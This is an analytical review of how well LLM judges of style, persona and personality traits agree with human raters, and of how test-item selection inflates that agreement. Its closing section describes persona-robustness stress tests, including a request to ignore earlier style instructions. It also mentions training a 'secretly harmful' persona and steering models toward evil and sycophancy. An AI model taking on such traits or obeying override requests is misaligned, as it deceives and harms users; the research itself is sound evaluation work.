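For toxicity, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first of the eight judges on forced-choice labels and Mistral Small ranked seventh. Against response sets, Mistral Small was the best judge, and Sonnet's filtering decisions were 30% less consistent with people's than Mistral Small's were. The gap was 34% in the first draft of the paper, which covered only toxicity, and 31% in the final version that Guerdan and colleagues published with nine judges. These gaps are worst cases, and on one of the sentence tasks, choosing by Cohen's kappa gave the judge that best estimated how common the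 property was. But for the fluency of summaries, choosing by one of the measures that compare vote splits gave GPT-3.5 Turbo instead of Sonnet, which added 28 percentage points to the error in the estimated share of fluent summaries.

Guerdan and colleagues had only forced-choice ratings from people in this experiment, not response sets, so they had to assume a value for $\beta$, the probability that a rater who chose the negative label would also have accepted the positive one. If $\beta$ is 0.3 for toxicity, 30% of the "not toxic" ratings came from people who would also have accepted "toxic". The researchers tried a range of values for people based on those they measured in the judges, which ran from 0.1 to 0.53 for fluency alone. Selecting judges with measures based on gold labels gave poor choices even when $\beta$ was small for people. The best of the measures that compare vote splits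 did nearly as well as response sets until $\beta$ reached about 0.2 to 0.3.

The experiment shows that judges resolve these choices differently from one another, so they probably also differ from people. It is weaker evidence that response sets are the better standard, because Guerdan and colleagues define good filtering and accurate rates by the same response sets that their preferred measure uses. Part of that measure's advantage therefore comes from the definitions.

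### From toxicity to style

The 30% figure comes from a task on toxic comments, which Guerdan and colleagues selected because raters had disagreed about them. None of the other ten tasks involves rating style either. The figure therefore shouldn't be applied to a sarcastic or formal chatbot, especially since nobody has measured $\beta$ for style.

The mechanism probably carries over to style, and may be stronger there, because a reply can be casual, sarcastic and warm at once, whereas "toxic" and "not toxic" exclude each other, at least on paper. Many of the errors that Smith and colleagues' classifier made on its 217 styles may have been labels that any reader would accept. Correcting a judge's count would not help here, because even a perfect correction would only reproduce the rate given by the gold labels. If all of a chatbot's replies were like the one about the train, that rate would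 be 0% for sarcasm.

A developer can avoid much of the problem by asking about one style at a time. A rater can then answer yes to both "Is this reply sarcastic?" and "Is this reply casual?", and the answers together form a response set. Raters may still disagree over whether mild irony counts as sarcasm, and a third option for replies that could go either way would record these borderline cases.

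But forced choice measures something that response sets miss. Someone building a sarcastic chatbot may care more about whether a reply strikes users as sarcastic than about whether they could call it sarcastic. Only three of the ten raters in the example chose "sarcastic" when they had to pick one label, which suggests that the sarcasm is not very prominent. Guerdan and colleagues recommend that developers who already have forced-choice labels collect both kinds of answer on a small subset. In their simulations, this worked almost as well as having response sets for everything. For style, collecting both seems worthwhile anyway, since they measure different things.

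### Agreement on persona and on consistency

In actual ratings of style, the amount of disagreement depends heavily on the question. *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens when a user tells a language model to answer as, for example, a cardiologist. The team, a different one from the team that collected the live ratings in 2022, took requests from real chat logs, wrote a version of each with the role and one without, and had a simulated user continue the conversation for three to five turns. A language model wrote a checklist of yes-or-no questions for each request, and a judge, Qwen3.5-397B, answered them.

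Three annotators then answered the same checklists for 100 pairs of responses without knowing which response in each pair had the persona, making 2,443 judgements in all. The table gives Cohen's kappa between the judge and each annotator.

| What the checklist covers | Annotator 1 | Annotator 2 | Annotator 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embodies the persona | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Depth of expertise | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.76 |
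| Complete and usable procedure | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Correct claims about the field | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| No unsupported specifics | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.63 |
| Keeps to earlier decisions and facts | 0.55 | 0.43 | 0.57 |
| Suitable tone and genre | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.54 |
| Same style across turns | 0.51 | 0.06 | 0.25 |
| All questions together | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.70 |

The judge and the annotators agreed very well on whether a response embodied its persona, but poorly on whether the style stayed the same from turn to turn. Ji and colleagues suggest that the persona gives everyone an explicit description to check against. For style across turns, the annotators had to decide for themselves how much a voice could vary before it counted as a change. They also agreed only weakly with one another on this, so the judge is not the only source of the disagreement. Ji and colleagues therefore use their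 scores for style consistency, tone and genre only as description.

Some of the low kappa may come from lopsided labels, since the models scored high on keeping the same style and most of the answers were presumably "yes". Raw agreement on those questions would help to show how much. It would also help a developer decide whether raters need better examples of lapses, because they disagree only on the few "no" answers, or a better definition, because they disagree on half the conversations.

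High agreement is limited evidence here too, because a language model wrote the questions the annotators answered. A kappa of 0.83 means that one annotator applied the persona checklist much as the judge did, but it doesn't show that the checklist contained the right questions about the persona.

### Whether people and judges find the same items hard

If people and judges struggled with the same replies, a developer could treat disagreement among human raters as a warning that the judge is unreliable on those replies too. Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, tested whether this holds for summaries of news articles. Their data contained 1,600 summaries, each rated from 1 to 5 for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance by three experts and five crowdworkers. "Consistency" here means that the article supports the summary's claims, not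 that the style is stable. They had 17 small open models, with 0.8 to 14 billion parameters, rate the same summaries.

Raters differ in strictness, and a harsh rater's 3 may mean the same as a generous rater's 4. Cong and colleagues handled this with a many-facet Rasch model, a tool from educational testing. For summary $i$, rater $r$ and dimension $d$ (such as fluency), the model sets the odds of a rating of $c+1$ rather than $c$:

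$$\ln\frac{p_{c+1}}{p_c} = Q_i - S_r - D_d - T_c$$

Here $p_c$ is the probability of a rating of $c$, $Q_i$ is the quality of the summary, $S_r$ is how strict the rater is, $D_d$ is how hard it is to get a high rating on that dimension, and $T_c$ is how hard it is to get from a rating of $c$ to the next one up. Once fitted, the model predicts an average rating for every combination of summary, rater and dimension. The "residual hardness" of a summary on one dimension is the average distance between the actual ratings and the predicted ones. If the model predicts a 4 from each of three raters and they give 5, 4 and 2, the hardness is (1 + 0 + 2) / 3 = 1.

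Cong and colleagues fitted the model once to the people and once to the judges, then compared the results. The table gives Spearman's correlations.

| People | Judges | Quality of summaries | Hardness of items |
|---|---|---|---|
| All eight | All 17 | 0.37 | 0.09 |
| All eight | The seven largest | 0.41 | 0.04 |
| Three experts | The seven largest | 0.69 | 0.09 |

The larger judges ranked the summaries in much the same order as the experts, but how hard an item was for one group had almost no relation to how hard it was for the other. Cong and colleagues called an item hard for a group if its hardness was above that group's median. By this measure, checking a summary against the article was hard for the judges in 75% of cases and for people in 51%, while rating coherence was hard for the judges in 35% and for people in 57%.

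The gap between 0.69 and 0.09 probably exaggerates the real difference. The estimate of a summary's quality uses every rater and all four dimensions, while the estimate of an item's hardness uses only three to eight human ratings. Measurements that noisy would correlate weakly even if people and judges found exactly the same items hard. Comparing one half of the human raters with the other half would show how high the correlation could have been.

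Hardness may also mean different things for people and for the judges. The model gives each summary a single quality for all four dimensions, so the ratings of a fluent summary full of false claims will be far from the model's predictions even if every rater agrees. Among people, hardness rose as agreement between raters fell, with correlations around −0.85 when near misses count as partial agreement. Among the judges, these correlations were weaker, ranging from −0.37 to −0.62. Cong and colleagues call hardness a diagnostic of unstable ratings, not a measure of how difficult an item really is.

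The coherence result is the closest to style, since both depend on an overall impression of the writing. The judges found coherence easy, in the sense that their ratings were close to what the model predicted. That would also happen if they all relied on the same crude cue, so the result doesn't show that they judge coherence well. Developers can't assume that a judge will get a reply right just because people clearly agree about it. The study used small judges and a single dataset without conversations, so we don't know how often this happens when a frontier model judges chat.

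### Matching people as well as they match each other

Developers often defend a judge by pointing out that it agrees with people about as well as people agree with each other. Ji and colleagues found a kappa of 0.62 among their annotators over all the questions, and kappas of 0.60, 0.69 and 0.70 between the judge and the annotators. They conclude that the judge applies the checklists broadly as people do.

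This is a fair answer to anyone who demands near-perfect agreement on a question that divides people. On this sample and with these instructions, replacing one annotator with the judge would leave average agreement about the same. That is useful to a developer who would otherwise rely on a single annotator.

An automatic judge can agree with human raters more than they agree with each other, although agreement among people is often called a ceiling. Suppose that half of a chatbot's replies are warm and that each rater mislabels a random 20% of them. Two raters are both right about 64% of replies and both wrong about 4%, so they agree on 68%, with a kappa of 0.36. A perfect judge would agree with each rater on 80%, with a kappa of 0.60. A judge that agrees with raters only as much as they agree with each other is about as accurate as one rater, while a majority vote of three raters would be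 right 90% of the time. If annotators made the same kind of random errors but had a kappa of 0.62 among themselves, a perfect judge could reach about 0.79.

Agreement with human raters can hide a pattern in an automatic judge's errors. Suppose 50 of 100 replies are warm, and 20 of those are plainly worded, such as "I'll stay here while you look for it." The judge recognises warmth only when it comes with exclamation marks or endearments, so it misses those 20 but labels the other 80 correctly. Like each rater, it is 80% accurate. It agrees with each rater on 68% of replies, with a kappa of 0.36, which matches the agreement between raters and so passes the usual standard.

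Suppose the developer then tells the chatbot to stop using exclamation marks and endearments. It is as warm as before, but all 50 warm replies are now plainly worded. The raters' errors still cancel out, and they find about 50 warm replies in each version. The judge's count falls from 30 to 0. More raters would make the human figure more accurate, but running the judge again would reduce only the variation between runs. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) measured that variation across several tasks.

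Ji and colleagues' data show how a comparison with human agreement could mislead. The Qwen judge's kappas with the annotators on whether a model keeps to its earlier decisions and facts (0.43 to 0.57) were not far below the overall figure for human agreement. But when four judges scored the same 200 pairs, Qwen's and Gemini's scores for this kind of consistency were slightly higher with a persona, by 0.11 and 0.12 on a 5-point scale, while those from GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8 were lower by 0.45 and 0.40. At least two of the judges must have the direction of the effect wrong, so Ji and colleagues treat the improvement as specific to their main judge.

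The standard is easiest to meet where people agree least. If raters had a kappa near zero on whether a style stayed the same, a judge that answered at random would agree with them about as well as they agreed with each other. A pooled figure can hide this. The 0.62 in Ji and colleagues' study covers everything from factual claims to tone, so a judge can reach it by doing well on the factual questions. Judges should at least be compared with raters separately for each quality. Low agreement between single raters need not be the limit, because the live ratings from 2022 became highly repeatable when averaged over about 100 conversations.

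Rating indeterminacy makes the comparison even less meaningful. In the example of the late train, all ten raters would have accepted either label, but two raters picked at random would give the same one 53% of the time. A judge that chose "casual" would agree with 70% of the raters and appear better than a person, while one that chose "sarcastic" would agree with 30% and appear much worse.

A more informative check is to read the replies that several raters all labeled the same way but the judge labeled differently. If these replies have something in common, such as plain wording, the judge has a systematic error that an agreement figure would not reveal. Cong and colleagues tried to predict a related group, the 23% of items that were easy for people but hard for judges, using a classifier based on features such as vocabulary, length and the number of digits. Given one item from that group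 and one from outside it, the classifier ranked the right one higher 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, so for now a developer would learn more by reading the replies.

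## How the choice of test items sets a judge's agreement with people

How often a judge agrees with people depends heavily on which replies they both rate. Almost any judge will agree with people about whether an insult or an apology is ruder, but disagreement is much more likely when both replies are slightly curt. A developer can therefore get a high or a low agreement figure for the same judge by choosing different replies.

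The choice of items can change agreement a lot, even within one set of ratings. In *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026), annotators compared 175 pairs of dialogues and chose the system that would satisfy the user more, or "about the same". Two judges, Gemma 4 and GPT-5-mini, agreed with them on 59.0% of ratings on average. Agreement was 83.2% on the pairs where the two judges agreed with each other, with ties left out. Ties explain part of the difference, because annotators called a tie in 22% of ratings, while the judges did so for 0.6% and 7.4% of pairs. But ties matter to a developer comparing two versions of one chatbot, because many of their replies will be about equally warm or formal, and a judge that almost never calls a tie will report differences that people don't see.

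### Pairs from opposite ends of the scale

Research on persona vectors relies heavily on judges. A persona vector is a direction in a language model's internal activations that corresponds to a trait, such as sycophancy. Researchers strengthen the trait by adding the vector while the model writes, which they call steering. They usually measure the increase by having GPT-4.1 mini score each reply from 0 to 100.

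Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, used such scores to find when persona vectors form during the training of OLMo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters. To check the judge, they had two people compare pairs of replies, one scored below 20 and the other above 70. The table shows how often each person agreed with the judge about which reply showed more of the trait.

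| Trait | First person | Second person |
|---|---|---|
| Evil | 28 of 30 (93%) | 29 of 30 (97%) |
| Sycophantic | 27 of 30 (90%) | 28 of 30 (93%) |
| Impolite | 28 of 30 (93%) | 37 of 38 (97%) |
| Humorous | 26 of 30 (87%) | 79 of 92 (86%) |

The replies in every pair were at least 50 points apart, so the check shows that the judge can usually tell a strong trait from a weak or absent one. Even then, people disagreed with the judge on about one in seven humorous pairs.

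The study's results depend on much finer distinctions. Moskvoretskii and colleagues count a reply as expressing a trait if it scores at least 50, and they measure steering by the change in the average score. In one example, an early version of the model was steered towards humour and asked how a refrigerator keeps things cold. Its reply, a mildly playful exchange about ice in the freezer, scored 39.6. No pair in the human check could have included that reply, so the check can't show whether people would find it funnier than a reply that scored 30.

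The 91% overall agreement is compatible with very different levels of accuracy on close pairs. Suppose the judge's errors follow a bell curve of the same width everywhere on the scale, and people agree with it on 91% of pairs that are 70 points apart. They would then agree with it on only about 58% of pairs that are 10 points apart. If instead the judge's scores are exact and people carelessly pick the wrong item 9% of the time, they would agree with it on 91% of pairs at any distance.

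Averaging reduces random error. Moskvoretskii and colleagues scored 200 replies for each condition, enough to detect a fairly small change in the average if the judge's errors are random. The human check doesn't show that they are. A judge that gave 85 to every reply with an open insult and 10 to every other reply could pass such a check, but its scores wouldn't change when a chatbot went from friendly to curt.

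*Steering at the Source* (2026) has a similar check, which pairs replies the judge scored above 80 with replies it scored from 10 to 30. The trait comparison used only coherent replies, which is sensible because people might otherwise reject a reply for being garbled. Three people agreed with the judge on 29 of 30 comparisons for humour and all 30 for passion. But these comparisons covered only ten pairs per trait, and even perfect agreement on ten pairs is compatible with a true agreement rate as low as 69%.

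### Studies that depend on middling scores

Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Dosing*, built a system that takes a requested average trait score of 20, 40, 60 or 80 and sets the steering strength meant to produce it. When they requested those four levels of sycophancy from Qwen3 8B, its replies to new questions averaged 12.9, 37.1, 56.3 and 80.5. Across seven traits, the average error for each of the three models tested was between 4.7 and 6.2 points. These averages include only the requested scores that the system could reach, which were 14 to 22 of the 28 for each model.

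GPT-4.1 mini scored both the replies used to set the steering strength and those used to test it. The small errors therefore show that a given strength produces similar scores on new questions, but not that people would find the replies at 40 more sycophantic than those at 20. Jin and colleagues define intensity as whatever a specified judge measures, so the result supports their claim. A developer who wants users to find a chatbot mildly warm also needs evidence from people.

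A 10-point change can also decide how researchers classify a trait. In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) sorted 53 traits in two models, partly by whether steering raised the score by at least 10 points. Their judge was gpt-oss-20b, one of the two models under study. They validated it by comparing its scores with GPT-4.1 mini's on evil, hallucination and sycophancy. To justify using GPT-4.1 mini as the standard, they relied on human ratings from the 2025 paper that introduced persona vectors. Yet their list includes traits as subtle as a clinician's epistemic humility. Moving the cut-off to 5 or 15 points changed the labels of up to ten traits per model, and they describe the labels as coarse.

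In *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs*, Geng, Abend and colleagues (2026) gave people a more representative set of replies. Their judge was also GPT-4.1 mini, and it rated replies on a scale from one trait to its opposite. They sampled 100 replies, roughly matching the proportions that the judge had placed near the intended trait, in the middle and near the opposite trait, but added extra replies from the last group because it was rare. Four annotators read each reply on its own and chose the trait, its opposite or "hard to tell". The judge agreed with them on 73% of replies, and they agreed with one another on 76%.

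The choice of replies can't explain the whole drop from 91% to 73%, because the traits were different and labelling a single reply is harder than choosing between two. In a pair, a weak example of a trait can also win because the other reply shows even less of it. Geng and colleagues used the judge only to select strong examples, with scores near the ends of the scale. Even among these, the annotators' most common answer was the intended trait for only 79%, ambiguous for 15% and the opposite trait for 6%.

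### The same judge with a narrower range of replies

Correlations also depend on which replies people rate. In *Extracting Persona Subspaces Through Iterative Nullspace Projection For Modulation* (2026), two people and GPT-4.1 mini rated 120 replies from models steered at different strengths. The two people's ratings had a Pearson correlation of 0.948, and the judge's average correlation with them was 0.786. These correlations are better evidence about middling scores than comparisons of extremes are, but varying the strength also widens the range of scores, which tends to raise correlations.

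Suppose the judge's score is the human rating plus a random error. If the human ratings have a standard deviation of $s$ and the errors have a standard deviation of $e$, the correlation is

$$r = \frac{s}{\sqrt{s^2 + e^2}}$$

Suppose a judge's errors have a standard deviation of 15 points. In a sample drawn mostly from the two ends of the scale, the human ratings might have a standard deviation of 36, which gives a correlation of 36/39, or 0.92. Among replies from two similar versions of a chatbot, the human ratings might have a standard deviation of only 8, and the correlation falls to 8/17, or 0.47. The judge's errors are the same size in both cases, but in the second they are larger than most of the differences it has to detect.

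Using several judges doesn't solve this problem. *PERSONA* (2026) reports that judges from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all gave higher trait scores as steering became stronger, and treats this as evidence that its findings are robust. This agreement makes a quirk of one judge an unlikely explanation, but the steering ranged from suppressing a trait to strongly amplifying it, so the test did not involve small changes. The judges could also share an error, such as mistaking exclamation marks for extraversion, which only human ratings would reveal.

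### PersonaEval and its two samples

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) deliberately built *PersonaEval* from hard items, whereas the persona-vector checks used easy pairs. They argue that a judge that can't work out who is speaking can't assess how well a chatbot plays a character. Each item has two turns of dialogue and names only the first speaker. The judge reads a profile of each candidate and estimates the probability that each is the second speaker.

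The test has 28,565 items. Of these, 26,208 come from English novels and 1,658 from Chinese scripts, and each has four candidates. The remaining 699 come from videos in which experts explain a subject to people at five levels, from a child to another expert, and the candidates are those five levels. For the novels and scripts, three text-embedding models each picked a wrong candidate whose profile closely resembled the real speaker's.

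Zhou and colleagues then dropped replies shorter than 25 tokens, such as "Exactly", because it is hard to tell who said them. To remove easy items, they also dropped those where the model Qwen-max gave the right answer a probability above 50%. About a quarter of the initial pool of more than 110,000 items remained.

Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest accuracy, at 68.8%, followed by DeepSeek-R1 at 64.8% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 62.0%. Random guessing among the four candidates would score 25%. Qwen-max scored 36.1%, but the filter had removed the items it found easy. The filter probably lowered the other models' scores as well, so 68.8% does not estimate how often Gemini would identify a speaker in ordinary dialogue. Zhou and colleagues recommend treating the test as a set of hard cases for Qwen and similar models, and filtering future tests with several different models.

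These scores also come from models available in 2025. Accuracy rose with general capability, from 33.4% for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 58.2% for GPT-4.1, so newer models would probably do better. Gemini 2.5 Pro's top two choices already included the right speaker 92.6% of the time.

Twenty students, half of them doctoral students, averaged 90.8% on 50 items. Zhou and colleagues compare this with Gemini's 68.8% and conclude that judges perform far below human level. However, they chose the 50 items from those that DeepSeek-R1 had answered wrongly with high confidence, whereas Gemini's score covers the whole test. The 22-point gap therefore combines the difference between people and Gemini with the difference between the two sets of items. Comparing the students with DeepSeek-R1 on the 50 items would also be unfair, because only items it had answered wrongly were eligible and its score on them is therefore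 zero.

Zhou and colleagues defend their choice of items as conservative, arguing that if people do this well on items that are difficult for a model, they would do even better on a random sample. This holds if the same items tend to be hard for both. But if people and the model made independent errors, people would score the same on the model's errors as on the whole test. Cong and colleagues found almost no relation between the summaries that were hard for people and those that were hard for judges, so Zhou and colleagues can't simply assume shared difficulty.

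Choosing items that the model got confidently wrong could even raise the human score. When a dialogue has too little evidence to identify the speaker, a well-calibrated model spreads its probability over several candidates, so such items are less likely to be chosen. The chosen items may instead contain a decisive clue that the model missed. But they will also include items with a wrong answer key, which would lower the human score. In one of the paper's examples, from *A Storm of Swords*, the key lists Tywin Lannister as the speaker, but the speaker is his son Tyrion, as argued in the accompanying analysis. We can't tell which effect is larger without a random sample.

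The human score also comes mostly from novels, which supplied 45 of the 50 items. The students were right 93% of the time on those and 60% of the time on the three items from Chinese scripts. Three items are too few for a reliable estimate, so the overall 90.8% is not a human baseline for all three parts of the test.

The study shows that a strong model can be confidently wrong about items that most people get right. This is a serious problem for judging role-play, though the errors may not come from misjudging style. In one example, Harry Potter's thoughts mention Ron, and the next speaker addresses Harry. Gemini chose Hermione as the speaker because the reply sounded too measured for Ron. Gemini may have judged the tone reasonably, but it missed the best clue to who was speaking. This problem may never arise for a judge that scores a chatbot, because the judge is already told which character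 the chatbot is meant to play.

### Easy and hard versions of one test

*Do LLMs Understand Personality?* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tests the effect of difficulty more cleanly, because it measures both judges and people on an easy set and a hard set from the same source. Each item combines a personality profile, a line of dialogue and a reply. In the easy set, the wrong item replaces the profile with its opposite, so the judge has to tell, for example, whether a reply fits high or low agreeableness. In the hard set, the wrong items involve a different trait, such as a reply written for high extraversion when the profile specifies high agreeableness.

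The judges and three human annotators rated each combination from 1 to 5. The table shows how often the right combination outscored a wrong one, with ties counting as half, and how often it outscored every wrong one in its group.

| Rater and measure | Easy set | Hard set |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, pairs | 98.5% | 78.9% |
| People, pairs | 99.6% | 90.5% |
| GPT-5.4, whole groups | 97.0% | 44.6% |
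| People, whole groups | 98.0% | 75.0% |

The whole-group figures exaggerate the change in difficulty, because a hard group has two wrong combinations and an easy group has one. On pairs, GPT-5.4 was about one point behind people on the easy set and almost 12 points behind on the hard set. These gaps are approximate, because the human figures come from only 50 groups in each set. A developer who tested only opposites would have concluded that GPT-5.4 was almost as good as a person.

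Ties partly explain the low whole-group scores. The two measures together imply that GPT-5.4 ranked 97% of pairs in the easy set correctly, tied 3% and reversed none. Llama 3.1, a smaller model, got only 3.9% of the hard groups right, while random guessing without ties would get a third, so it must very often have given the right combination the same score as a wrong one. On a five-point scale, two versions of a reply that differ slightly in character can easily both get a 4.

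Li and colleagues' own method, PRISM, produces a finer-grained score. It uses a model to estimate the probability that a reply fits the profile in three respects (what the speaker is trying to do, how they relate to the other person, and their choice of language) and averages the estimates. With Qwen 2.5 as the judge, PRISM raised accuracy on hard groups from 36.5% to 68.2%, but on pairs only from 71.7% to 80.9%. Much of the gain on hard groups probably comes from breaking ties. On pairs, PRISM with Qwen was only two points ahead of GPT-5.4 with an ordinary prompt.

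Some of the difficulty also comes from the answer key. One reply in the hard set thanks a friend for being "an amazing partner in this journey" and offers to take them out to dinner. Li and colleagues count it as wrong for high agreeableness because it was written for high extraversion, though many readers would say it fits both. This is again the problem of multiple acceptable labels, and it may be one reason people got only 75% of the hard groups right.

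### Judges that repeat themselves

A developer can measure a judge's repeatability without human ratings by running the judge several times on the same answers. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) did this with two small open models as judges and compared their scores with human ratings. Each judge scored 300 answers three times. The answers came from a very small GPT-2 model and covered facts, mathematics, reasoning, writing and following instructions. Nine people rated the quality of each answer from 0 to 100.

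| | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Same score all three times | 97.3% | 92.3% |
| Correlation with people | 0.275 | 0.340 |
| Average error, in points | 27.7 | 18.6 |
| Average score minus human average | +23.0 | +9.5 |

Llama was more repeatable than Qwen but less accurate. Noise in the human ratings can't explain the low correlations, because the average correlation between two people was 0.967. These were weak judges rating general quality, so the figures are weak evidence of how well a frontier model would judge style. But they show that a judge can be almost perfectly repeatable and still agree very poorly with people.

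In Tiwari's test, too, the judges' agreement with people depended on the items. On factual questions the correlations were 0.59 for Llama and 0.68 for Qwen, but on writing, the category closest to style, they were 0.16 and 0.13.

### A sample for detecting small changes

Suppose a developer wants to know whether an update has made a chatbot slightly less warm. The main part of the validation sample should be random pairs of replies to the same message, one from each version. People who don't know which version wrote which reply then choose the warmer one or say the two are about equally warm. This tests the judge on the difference it has to measure. The developer needs about 200 pairs with a clear human preference to reliably distinguish 60% agreement from guessing. If people call 40% of pairs a tie, the sample needs about 330 pairs in total.

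The developer should also have the judge score two separate batches of replies from the old version. The difference between their average scores shows how much the score can move when the chatbot hasn't changed. This comparison needs no human labels.

A random sample may contain few of the replies most likely to mislead the judge. The developer can add replies with middling scores and near misses, such as replies that are polite but cold or enthusiastic but uncaring. Cases where two scoring methods disagree are also useful. *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (2025) used only such cases to compare a language model's scores with scores derived from earlier human comparisons. Four new annotators agreed with the language model on all but one of the pairs they didn't call a tie. Testing only disagreements is an efficient way to choose between two methods, but it doesn't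 measure how accurate either is on the texts where they agree.

Deliberately adding replies also changes what the sample can estimate. *What Users Cannot See* (2026), a study of emotional support from language models, added replies across the range of scores for a relatively uncommon type of response so that experts would see both low and high cases. According to the paper, this sample can test agreement but can't show how common the response is. The study selected the replies using only one of its two judges' scores, which avoids tailoring the sample to both.

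The developer therefore needs to keep the random pairs separate from the added ones, or weight the results by how often each kind occurs. Suppose a judge agrees with people on 95% of pairs that are far apart and 60% of close pairs. A sample with equal numbers of each would give 77.5% agreement. If 90% of the real comparisons between the two versions are close, the judge's actual agreement is 0.9 × 60% + 0.1 × 95% = 63.5%.

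## Testing whether a trained character survives requests to drop it

A developer can give a chatbot a persona by describing it in a system prompt, the instructions the chatbot receives before the user's first message. Users can often undo this by telling the chatbot to stop acting. Character training puts the persona into the model's weights instead. Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI do this but have published few details. Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues released the first open version of the method in *Open Character Training* (2025), along with tests of how well the resulting character holds up. In one test, a user asks the chatbot to drop its persona, and a style classifier tries to identify the persona from the chatbot's response. If the classifier succeeds, they take this as a sign that the model has learned the character more deeply than a role it plays.

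### Eleven personas and two rounds of training

Maiya and colleagues trained three small open models, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B, on each of 11 personas: sarcastic, humorous, remorseful, nonchalant, impulsive, sycophantic, mathematical, poetic, flourishing (candid and devoted to humanity's good), loving and misaligned (secretly harmful). Each persona has a "constitution" of about ten first-person statements. The training is meant to change how a model replies more than what it says. When asked where to buy steroids, all the versions of Llama shown in the paper decline to help, but the sarcastic one jokes about Arnold Schwarzenegger and the poetic one talks about rivers carving stone.

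Training has two stages. In distillation, a larger model, GLM 4.5 Air, is given the constitution and answers prompts in character. The small model answers the same prompts without the constitution, and training then pushes it towards the larger model's answers and away from its own. In the introspection stage, the small model writes 10,000 reflections on its character and holds 2,000 conversations with a copy of itself, then trains on those texts. After this, its prompt does not need to describe the persona.

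### Eight requests to drop the persona

To test robustness, Maiya and colleagues had each model answer 500 prompts normally, then again with each of eight requests added. They fine-tuned ModernBERT, a small language model suited to classification, on the normal replies to identify which of the 11 personas had produced each one. They then applied the classifier to the replies written under the eight requests.

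They compared four ways of producing a persona: a system prompt containing the constitution, activation steering, distillation alone, and the full training. They trained the classifier on about 22,000 ordinary replies per base model, drawn from all four methods. Its score is the F1 averaged over the requests.

Personas from system prompts were the most fragile, and the replies often went back to sounding like a generic helpful assistant. Steering held up much better on Llama and Gemma but poorly on Qwen. The full training had the highest average score across the models, ahead of distillation alone. The Qwen result may depend on the steering strength, which Maiya and colleagues set by hand for each model (0.7 for Llama, 4.0 for Qwen and 525 for Gemma). Lambert (2025), one of the paper's co-authors, suggests in the post *Opening the black box of character training* that Qwen's built-in personality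 may also be more rigid and harder to train away.

The eight requests test two different things. Four ask the model to reply naturally or as itself. If training has made sarcasm the model's normal manner, a sarcastic reply obeys them. The other four ask for a neutral tone, no particular style, or the style of a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, so a sarcastic reply fails to follow the instruction. A model that had simply become worse at changing its style on request would score well on all eight. Developers may not want such a model, because a user who has just mentioned a death in the family should be able to turn the sarcasm off. Separate scores for the two kinds of request would show how much of the robustness is a failure to follow instructions.

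The comparison with system prompts is also uneven. One request tells the model to ignore any earlier instructions about style, which a system-prompted model has and a trained model does not. The result is still useful in practice because it shows which kind of persona users can easily remove, but it is weaker evidence about how deeply the model has learned the character.

### After a reply out of character

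Maiya and colleagues also tested whether a persona recovers after a bland start. The original, untrained model wrote the first reply, the user said "Tell me more," and a trained model wrote the second. A model that mostly imitates the conversation so far would continue in the bland style. The table gives the classifier's F1 on the second reply, averaged over the 11 personas.

| Training | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
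|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation only | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| Distillation and introspection | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.95 |

This test is better evidence of a changed default than the eight requests are, because nobody asked for a neutral style, so the model can stay in character without disobeying an instruction. But it covers only one further reply, and Maiya and colleagues did not run it on system prompts or steering.

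*Persona cartography charting language model personality* used a modified version of the same training to reduce the personality trait openness in Llama, then followed the model for 15 turns. A system prompt initially lowered the judge's openness scores, but they drifted back to where they had been without the prompt. The trained model's scores stayed down. The study is small, with 20 conversations for each method and a single trait, but it suggests that the advantage of training can last beyond a second reply.

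### What the classifier has to recognise

The classifier must choose one of the 11 personas, even if the sarcastic model gives a completely plain answer. Plain answers can't explain the high scores in the table, however. If two personas both produced plain replies, the classifier couldn't tell them apart, and the average F1 could not exceed 0.91 even if it identified the other nine perfectly. A score of 0.95 therefore means that nearly all the personas left recognisable traces.

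But the classifier can recognize a persona from a faint trace. Suppose a user asks how to boil an egg. The sarcastic model normally spends a paragraph mocking the question. When asked to be neutral, it gives ordinary instructions and ends with "Try not to burn the water." Most of the sarcasm has gone, but "sarcastic" is still the best of the 11 labels, so both replies count as full successes. The classifier doesn't measure how much of the persona remains or whether a user would notice it.

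Another weakness is that each training label records the persona a model was supposed to have, whether or not its replies showed it. This is a milder form of the circular labelling in Smith and colleagues' work on 217 styles. If the remorseful model began every reply with "I'm so sorry" and then answered with complete confidence, the classifier could learn to label any reply with that apology "remorseful". It would do the same for replies under pressure, even though the constitution describes a timid assistant that doubts its own skills. The test therefore measures whether replies under pressure resemble the ordinary ones, without checking that the ordinary ones fit the persona.

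A model's personality can be stable without being the intended one. In *Evaluation Drift in LLM Personality Induction*, Rajput, Song and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned five models on essays by people with known personality profiles. Fine-tuning made the models' questionnaire answers vary less when the prompts were reworded, but the essays lacked the cues needed to teach the intended personality. Ji and colleagues studied role prompts and found that most models scored higher on keeping a role's register across turns than on reflecting the role's perspective. That comparison is tentative because their judge agreed only weakly with people about consistency of style. If it also holds for trained personas, a classifier could recognise a character's way of talking even when the model keeps little else of the character.

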